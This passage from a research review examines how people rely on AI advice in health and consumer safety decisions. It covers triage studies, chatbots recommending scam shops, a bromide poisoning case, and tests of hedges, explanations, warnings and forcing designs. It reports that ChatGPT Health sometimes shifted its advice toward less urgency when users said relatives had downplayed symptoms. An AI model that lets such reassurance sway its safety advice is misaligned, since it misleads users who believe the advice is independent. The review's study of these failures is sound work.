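|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

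People given a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of that group named one. People in every group tended to choose too little care.

The 94.9% figure overstates how well the models did for a decision about safety. Someone with a bad headache needs to know whether to go to hospital more than they need the name of the condition. The models got the level of care wrong in more than four cases out of ten, so a user who followed that advice exactly would often have made the wrong choice.

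### Where the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. The average was about 69%, roughly 26 percentage points below the models' accuracy without participants. In at least 34% of conversations, participants saw a relevant condition but didn't include one in their final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine did not. One person whose scenario described gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

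Doctors rely heavily on a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the referral letter and the history were enough for doctors to reach the diagnosis they finally accepted. Without a doctor who knows which questions to ask, a chatbot user has to guess which symptoms matter.

Some of the models' answers were also misleading. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One answer recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the study lived in the UK.

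In one example, two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light in similar words. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one person mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The difference in advice may therefore be partly another result of an incomplete question.

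The larger loss came after the right answer had appeared. This counts as underreliance, but distrust doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Participants couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong ones suggested alongside it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

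The scoring exaggerates this loss somewhat. Participants were not penalized for listing wrong conditions, so one who copied every suggestion would have been marked correct about 69% of the time. Narrowing the list to the one or two most likely conditions was sensible, but it lowered the score.

The models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. Newer models know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would benefit or the gap between models and their users would grow. They tried to predict the human results by having an LLM play the patient, but failed. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores in each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

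It is also unclear how well the results apply to people who are actually ill. Participants had to pick out the important symptoms from a description with irrelevant details deliberately included, while a real patient can feel where the pain is. But a real patient may be frightened or confused, and may not realise they should mention that a headache came on suddenly.

### Changing one's mind about a symptom

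Bean's participants did not record an opinion before consulting the chatbot, so the experiment can't show which of them changed their minds. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked for a decision both before and after the advice. Their 600 participants lived in Germany and had no medical training. Each read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care, then chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care at home. They then saw an assessment of the same case by ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

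| The case needed | Right before and after Ada | Right before and after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 64% → 82% | 68% → 91% |
| A doctor, but not urgently | 83% → 83% | 84% → 86% |
| Self-care | 13% → 37% | 16% → 8% |
| All cases | 53.2% → 64.5% | 54.8% → 54.2% |

Ada improved people's decisions. ChatGPT left their overall accuracy unchanged, but after reading its answer, 39 people chose a more urgent option and 11 chose a less urgent one. In the overall score, an unnecessary appointment counts as much as a missed emergency, although a missed emergency is far more dangerous. ChatGPT may have helped people recognise emergencies, but only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case, so the improvement could be due to chance.

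Most people kept their first decision, including 83% of those who saw ChatGPT's answer. Among people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice, 28% of those using Ada (8 of 29) and 39% of those using ChatGPT (14 of 36) gave up the right decision. These rates are much lower than in Holbrook's drone experiments, perhaps because those participants had only a brief memory of an image, whereas many people have their own experience of back pain or a rash.

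The paper's figures for underreliance are less reliable. It reports that 63 of 170 people who were wrong at first switched after correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 people in the Ada group were wrong at first. For ChatGPT, it gives 38 out of 52 as 57%, but the correct percentage is 73%. The before-and-after percentages in the table are consistent with each other, so the main result doesn't depend on these numbers.

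Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the systems. Those who felt sure about a symptom saw little reason to consult anything. When the advice strongly contradicted what interviewees already thought, they often chose more urgent care, because they no longer knew what to believe and wanted a doctor to settle it. The film quiz, with its "I don't know" option, couldn't measure this kind of precaution. But the interviewees were friends, relatives and acquaintances of the researchers, and were discussing someone else's symptoms.

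Bean's participants tended to choose too little care, while Kopka's mostly chose too much, sending people to the doctor with problems they could have treated at home. This may be because many of Kopka's cases needed only self-care, so the only possible mistake was to do too much, whereas several of Bean's were serious.

In Kopka's main experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT the patient's whole description instead of having participants type their own questions. This removed the problem of incomplete questions, but ChatGPT still didn't improve accuracy. One reason may be that the systems were about as accurate as the public, so their advice could help only people who could tell when it was right. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, found that average accuracy at choosing the level of care was 47–62% for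 ordinary people, 58–70% for LLMs and 26–88% for symptom apps. An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, found that 91 American adults got 60.9% of cases right and 15 symptom checkers averaged 58%.

### Acting on advice in real life

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal question about health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

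In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had only discussed topics like hobbies with it. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore the more cautious measure of the chatbot's influence on personal decisions. Part of the baseline of about 60% may reflect easy suggestions that anyone might try, or a wish to please the researchers. Nobody checked whether participants had actually followed the advice.

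Luettgau's and Bean's experiments counted different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Bean's finding that people failed to use good advice. Bean's participants had to identify a particular correct answer, while Luettgau's only had to say they had followed advice from a conversation that could contain many suggestions. A participant who followed one suggestion and ignored nine could count as having followed the advice.

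The trial also can't measure overreliance, because the researchers tried to remove harmful advice. An automated filter checked every message and replaced any it judged harmful before the participant saw it. A later review found that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. So people were mostly following safe advice. Luettgau and colleagues add that the advice was probably not very technical, so the low rate of harm is weak evidence about the safety of answers to questions such as whether two medicines can be taken together.

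People were not clearly more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following the advice even when an AI grader rated it as hard to reverse or highly consequential. Those with the most severe problems followed advice least often, but 62% of them still did. These are correlations, since the researchers could not assign people to serious problems, and someone in serious trouble may have fewer alternatives. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI and had been told to treat it with caution.

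### How often health advice underrates the danger

Whether following AI advice is a mistake depends on how good the advice is. The most widely quoted figure on its quality comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, with 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 responses. The system had to recommend one of four options: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

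ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies, recommending seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It also overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 51.6% is 33 errors in 64 responses, all from four cases about asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The asthma cases produced 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the system underrated none of 128. The result therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger lay in how the illness might develop.

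In one response about asthma, the system identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A reader might find this reassuring because the answer mentioned the warning sign and gave a reason for dismissing it.

Other people's reassurance could also affect the advice. In borderline cases, the system changed its recommendation 13.3% of the time when the message said that family or friends had downplayed the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Just over half of all these changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable. But a person who types "my husband says it's nothing" could get advice swayed by the husband's opinion and believe it was independent.

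An irrelevant detail could also change the advice. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, a link to a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with normal test results.

The test method also affects the headline rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the same four emergency cases and varied how the questions were asked and answered (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*).

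| Question | Answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | Free text | 50% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | One letter only | 21% |

The free-text answers look worst, but they all advised the patient to get care that day, often adding that the patient should go to the emergency department if a further sign appeared. Graders recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours" and therefore as an error. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe, and did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient.

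About 60% of all the free-text answers were conditional in this way, with advice that depended on information the model didn't have, such as a blood sugar reading. Doctors would consider this good practice, but the user then has to take the reading and act on it. Bean's participants did badly when the choice was left to them, and relief may also make users less attentive to the condition attached to the advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results can't show how many users would complete the check.

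A test of newer models on questions about breathing problems gives lower rates, though still not negligible ones. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 responses from each of three models:

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency underrated, all responses | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Urgency underrated, high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |
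| Urgency overrated, all responses | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |

Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk cases, and even the best of the three underrated the danger in four of them. That 8% error rate is 640 times the break-even rate for the $5 phone call in the earlier example. A person who reads in an answer from even the best model that their breathlessness can wait should therefore still call a nurse line or a doctor.

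### What the advice leaves out

Incomplete advice can also be harmful. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions doctors had sent to specialists. At least three doctors rated the harm of taking or omitting each possible action, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The latest version compares 20 general-purpose and medical LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering.

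Following an AI system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Omissions are the hardest errors for users to notice because nothing in the answer is false.

In the benchmark, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, and every system did better than that. Imperfect advice may therefore help people who would otherwise ignore a problem, but it may leave those who would have seen a doctor worse off.

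These rates don't apply directly to the public. The questions came from doctors and included details that a patient might never think to mention, which suggests that lay users would get worse advice. But the cases had also puzzled a doctor enough to consult a specialist, and the scoring was strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

Wu and colleagues also had 101 doctors write plans for some of the cases, both with GPT-5.4 and with conventional resources. The doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4, but they often left out good recommendations from the model. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both the model's plans and the ones they actually wrote. That trained doctors left out good advice makes it less surprising that Bean's participants also failed to use it.

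### Smoke, roads and mushrooms

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran one of the few experiments to put people in what seemed like real danger. A robot led volunteers to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot directed people towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it, although they could have left the way they had come in. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people didn't leave by the route they knew.

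Dietvorst's participants reacted to mistakes in the opposite way. The volunteers in the smoke had no time to reflect. They may have assumed that a robot in a university building had a special emergency function, and they may have trusted the researchers not to lead them into danger. Still, the experiment weakens the hope that people would automatically become more careful in an emergency, and it suggests that one earlier mistake may not be enough to warn them.

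Satellite navigation has a longer record of real harm. In a 2017 study, Allen Lin and colleagues analysed 158 news reports of crashes, strandings and other serious incidents linked to navigation devices. Missing information about the road, such as its surface, contributed to about a quarter of the incidents. A driver can often see that a paved road has turned into a track, so some of these cases resemble automation bias in its strict sense, where people follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. News reports can't show how often this happens, though, because they don't cover the drivers who turn round.

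Contrary evidence is harder to see with wild mushrooms. Australian researchers tested three identification apps on photographs of 78 specimens and reported in 2023 that the best app named only about half correctly. The study didn't test users, so it doesn't measure how many people eat what an app calls edible. But a mistake can be fatal, and because symptoms may take hours to appear, feeling well soon after eating a mushroom is very poor evidence that the app was right.

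### Shops that aren't what they seem

A consumer safety decision can also lead to serious financial loss, and chatbots sometimes direct shoppers to fraudulent websites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a November test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites posed as real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold imitations.

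Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment, and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of such answers. Smaller brands, whose real web addresses shoppers are least likely to know, were more likely to lose out to fraudulent sites.

Android Authority reports that fraudsters copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, after it stopped operating as an independent business, and that cloned shops like this have appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. A shopper who remembers the brand could wrongly take its name as a sign that the site is genuine.

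Podqi counted what the chatbots showed, and nobody in the test bought anything, so the percentages don't measure overreliance. They do show that the hazard comes up often enough to justify a check. Finding the retailer's address on an old receipt or product label takes a minute and doesn't depend on what the chatbot found.

### A case of bromide poisoning

In 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues, doctors in Seattle, published a case in which AI advice seems to have contributed to a serious injury. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online, and used it for three months. He then came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. The doctors treated him for bromide poisoning and he recovered.

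The man's doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they don't know what he asked or what it replied. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide might have been a reasonable answer to a question about cleaning products. The man may have applied an answer about chemistry to his food, much as Bean's participants left out details that would have changed the advice.

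The case shows that harm can happen in this way, but not how often, because doctors publish unusual cases rather than uneventful ones. It also doesn't establish that the chatbot was the decisive cause, since the man had already decided to give up chloride and might have found bromide through an ordinary search. The doctors tested a version of ChatGPT that is now very old, and a current model's reply might well have included a question about what the substance was for.

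The man had three months to ask a pharmacist or search for "sodium bromide safe to eat", and either would probably have exposed the mistake. Bean, Kopka and Luettgau did not test questions of this kind, about household chemicals, recalled products or leftover food. Some of these may be easier for users than medical questions, because a label, a recall notice or a poisons helpline can answer them without a diagnosis. But the user has to mention the detail that matters, such as the heater's model number, the other cleaner already in the bucket or, in this case, the plan to eat the sodium bromide.

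## Interventions that change the answer

The man who ate sodium bromide may never have told the chatbot that he planned to eat it. People will keep leaving out such details, so researchers have tried changing the AI's answers to make mistakes easier to catch or less tempting to follow. In the car-shopping experiment, for example, the red numbers roughly doubled the share of people who chose correctly on the last pair. Other teams have added expressions of doubt, explanations, links or warnings, or had the AI withhold its advice. These changes can also lead people to reject more right answers, take longer or lose interest in using the system.

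### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the web, and all but one group also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. One group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", at the start of half the AI's answers. Another saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", on half. A control group saw the AI's answers without hedges. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

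| Group and type of answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, plain | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, plain | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, hedged | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, plain | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 52% | 17% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, because only the group that saw them clearly outperformed the control group (73% of questions right, compared with 64%). But within each group, the impersonal hedge reduced overreliance by 15 points and the first-person hedge by only 8, although the impersonal hedge also made people reject more right answers. The first-person group did well partly because it accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers, perhaps because reading "I'm not sure" several times made people warier of the whole system. Each person saw only two hedged wrong answers,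 so some of these differences may be chance.

Although the hedges were random, they probably helped by sending some people to a better source. In the first-person group, 34% said they had searched the web when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was plain. Having the AI at all reduced searching by much more, since 93% of the people without it searched the web, compared with only 19% of the control group. The people without AI also got 74% of the questions right and finished faster, though they were being compared with people using an AI that was wrong half the time.

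The hedges added little time overall. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the control group. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness, so a company might be tempted to choose them.

Reliance on an answer can depend heavily on the exact phrase that opens it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Hedging had a much smaller effect on the medical questions, perhaps because a full paragraph of information and links followed each hedge. Opening with "I'm not sure" might have equally little effect if four confident sentences about a flat battery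 follow.

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) later tested explanations and links to sources. The experiment's 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered half of them correctly. The researchers followed its one-sentence answers with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

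| Added to the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time when the answer was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% | 53 seconds | 65% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% | 63 seconds | 28% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% | 83 seconds | 47% |
| Both | 77% | 20% | 86 seconds | 26% |

(The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which is why people accepted the bare wrong answers more often than the bare right ones.)

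Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Providing sources reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which few interventions do, but added about half a minute when the answer was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

Providing both an explanation and sources may still be the better choice for an accurate chatbot. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people still accepted and rejected its answers at the same rates, they would make about 74% of their decisions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. But that calculation gives a missed danger the same weight as a needless precaution. A designer worried about false reassurance would have more reason to leave the explanation out.

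Both additions made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Participants could write one or say they were satisfied, but they never got a reply. When the answer was right and had both additions, only 13% wrote a question. This is harmless when the answer is right, but explanations reduced questions about wrong answers just as sharply.

The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. About six in ten of those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. People who open links may be more careful in general, so it is hard to say how much the pages themselves helped.

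Some participants treated links as a sign of quality, and 29 said they had gone against an answer because it had no links. Kim and colleagues didn't test links that failed to support a chatbot's claims, but they warn that such links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

An explanation can also expose a mistake by contradicting the answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this. One answer gave Brazil's share of South Americans as more than two-thirds, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the consistent ones. With only three such questions, the gap may have had other causes. Software that highlighted contradictions might widen the gap, but it would miss errors that contradict nothing else in the answer, and "the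 battery is probably low" can be wrong in this way.

### Why explanations can backfire

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied how explanations affect people's attitudes. Their 200 participants judged, with advice from an AI, whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half also saw how much each of the car's features contributed to the AI's recommendation. The AI was normally very accurate, so the researchers altered some of the data so that it would make clear mistakes.

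The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with these attitudes gave up correct judgements more often. They were not comparably more likely to correct a wrong judgement when the AI was right.

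This fits Skitka's flight simulator study, where students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors. However, Matschak and colleagues measured attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Some people may have followed the AI first and then decided that it was competent and responsible.

An explanation can also be convincing without being informative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three questions that people tend to confuse: whether an explanation seems coherent, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps someone decide. A chatbot's reasons for blaming a battery might seem coherent without reflecting how it reached that answer or helping someone decide what to do.

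Sun also worked on explaining where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from. For a carbon monoxide alarm, such an explanation might be "I can't tell a low battery from gas without knowing how the alarm beeped and whether anyone has a headache." That seems more useful than "I'm not sure", because it names something the user can find out. In Zheng's experiment, people usually acted on a specific error they had noticed and almost never on a vague suspicion. But a precise account of the missing information could also make the system seem more competent, and the user might then trust the rest of the answer too much.

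### Warnings about AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings with a medical task. Participants judged from pictures of tissue whether a patient had a fictitious disease, by deciding whether most cells were dark or light. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 samples. The recommendation was wrong for ten samples, all with the same 60-to-40 mixture of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples alone.

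In the first experiment, some people were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. The other two used a general warning that AI systems can be biased or mistaken. Each message appeared before the task. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong, and how often they misclassified equally mixed samples that it got right.

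| Experiment | Message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 5% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 6% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 13% |

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error rather than accuracy, but their evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In the first experiment, people told the AI was "20% wrong" did clearly better than those told nothing, though only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The difference between people told "20% wrong" and those told "80% correct" could easily have been due to chance.

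The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, which used the same wording and nearly the same procedure. Averaging the two experiments, weighted by size, gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. This difference is probably a better estimate of the warning's effect than either result alone.

The third experiment offers some support for a delayed benefit from the warning. After the AI was switched off, people who had used it without reading the warning still made its mistake in 24% of cases, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't statistically clear at that point either.

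The warnings made participants reject little or no extra correct advice, unlike the general warning in the invented chatbot example near the start. Participants could look at the cells to check whether the advice was right. Someone asking a chatbot about an alarm can't see inside the sensor, and might respond to a warning by distrusting good and bad advice alike.

In the first experiment, participants who had read no message about the AI's accuracy followed many of its errors even though they knew it was wrong fairly often. They estimated its error rate at 22%, above the actual 17%, so underestimating the error rate doesn't explain why they followed its mistakes.

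A standing medical disclaimer, such as a line advising people to consult a doctor, is even less likely to be noticed than a message on its own screen before a task. The small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment didn't lower trust in false health claims. Many chatbots have largely stopped including disclaimers in their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found them in 26% of models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and about 1% in 2025. Later models may behave differently. The decline removes a prompt to see a doctor, but it may have changed behaviour less than such a large drop would suggest, because people soon learn to skip a sentence that appears under every answer.

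### Declining to answer

An AI could also give no advice when it has no reliable answer. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how this affects people's response to the advice it does give, using the personal finance decisions described earlier. Their 455 participants made eight decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing any AI advice. One group got advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two of the middle decisions, picked at random, it displayed "No advice available."

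Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial knowledge highly, 38% of those who always got advice switched to the recommended option, compared with 53% of those who had earlier seen the AI decline to advise. Among everyone else, the rate was 73% for those who always got advice and 68% for those who had seen the AI decline, a difference that may be due to chance. For the self-rated experts, seeing the AI decline prevented the drop in acceptance that occurred when it advised them every time, but didn't raise acceptance above its starting level.

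The experts also found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

All the advice was sound, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance. In some cases the AI recommended one good option to a person who had already chosen another, so switching gained them nothing. If the AI had been wrong more often, the same increase in acceptance could have caused harm.

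Declining to answer protects people only if the AI does it when it would otherwise be wrong. Suppose two chatbots are each asked 100 questions that they can't answer correctly. One gives users 59 wrong answers and declines the rest, while the other gives only four wrong answers and declines the rest.

Those figures wouldn't show which chatbot was more accurate overall, because they leave out the questions each could answer. They also wouldn't show how often a chatbot declined to answer when its answer would have been right, which is the chatbot equivalent of underreliance.

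The finance participants could fall back on their own first choice at no risk, but a tired user whose alarm has gone off might go to bed. An AI that declines to say whether there is gas in the house should therefore still advise everyone to go outside.

### Pointing to a problem without prescribing an action

An AI can point out that a decision matters and leave the choice to the person. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important without suggesting a move. In the rest, players had no help.

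Both kinds of help were better than none, and revealing the move produced the best play at the critical moment. But players who had been given a move then made more mistakes and took longer to decide once they were on their own again, apparently because they had stopped following the position closely. Players who saw only a flag slowed down, thought harder, and played better on the following moves as well.

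The flag helped strong players most, giving them over 70% of the benefit of being told the move. This is a problem for consumer safety because most people know little about boilers or rashes. "Pay attention to this alarm" is no use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. "A headache would change this advice" is closer to what a novice needs because it names the evidence.

Poulidis and colleagues recommend explicit instructions when there is no time to think. On that view, a chatbot should tell someone who has a headache and whose alarm is sounding to get out, and use more open-ended prompts for slower decisions, such as whether to keep using an old heater. The chess tool was highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether flags make people less likely to accept wrong advice. A flag doesn't suggest a move, so people can't copy a wrong one, but they may relax when no flag appears.

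### Whether the cue lands on the wrong answers

Cues such as a hedge, a red number or a warning can make people less willing to accept an answer. Unless a cue also leads people to better evidence, it helps only if it appears on more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about safety and gets 100 wrong. People normally accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and do the opposite of what it says when they reject one. Adding a cue to 100 of the answers cuts their acceptance rate to 40%.

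| Where the cue appears | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90 | 90 | 820 |
| At random: 10 wrong, 90 right | 85 | 135 | 780 |
| 40 wrong, 60 right | 70 | 120 | 810 |
| 70 wrong, 30 right | 55 | 105 | 840 |

The change in correct decisions is

fall in acceptance × (wrong answers with the cue − right answers with the cue)

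For the last row, this is 0.5 × (70 − 30), or 20 more correct decisions.

The cue in the third row is informative, marking 40% of the wrong answers and only about 7% of the right ones, yet people end up worse off than with no cue. Right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so to help, a cue has to be more than nine times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one. This threshold rises as the chatbot gets more accurate. A disclaimer on every answer can't meet it because it is equally likely to appear on right and wrong answers.

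The requirement is looser when people respond to a cue by checking the AI's advice instead of doing the opposite. Suppose the 50 extra rejections in each version become $5 phone calls that catch four in five errors and never contradict a right answer. Even the random cue would then catch 4 errors for $250, while the cue in the last row would catch 28 for the same money. Checking is probably also why random hedges improved accuracy on the medical questions. The AI was right half the time on those questions, so the hedges fell equally on right and wrong answers, and the formula predicts no change. The improvement most likely came from the web searches.

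Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If every answer in the example were reassuring, rejecting a right one might waste an hour outside, while accepting a wrong one might be fatal. The random cue leads to nine needless precautions for every useful one, so it would be worthwhile if a missed danger were more than nine times as bad as a needless precaution. Carbon monoxide easily meets that condition. But the same cue on alarming answers would persuade some people to stay in the house. Designers therefore have good reason to add a doubt cue to "it's safe" more readily than to "get out", though people may stop heeding a cue that is needless nine times out of ten.

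A good cue also creates a risk that people will check unmarked answers less. In the last row, 30 of the 900 unmarked answers are wrong, or about 3%, which is far above the 1-in-8,000 break-even rate for a phone call about a $50,000 harm. Kim and colleagues found no sign that people took a missing hedge to mean an answer was correct, since the impersonal group accepted 67% of unhedged wrong answers, the same as the control group, but the hedges in that study were random. If a chatbot's hedges were usually justified, users would have good reason to trust its unhedged answers more, and the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

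## Interventions that change what the user does before accepting

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can see or accept advice, so it is harder to skip than a hedge or a warning. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted writing, gives examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs", and having doctors consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

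### Deciding first, waiting or asking

The usual starting point is an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, so participants could catch the mistake by looking at the photograph.

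The experiment had three forcing designs. In one, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw a suggestion only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

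| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

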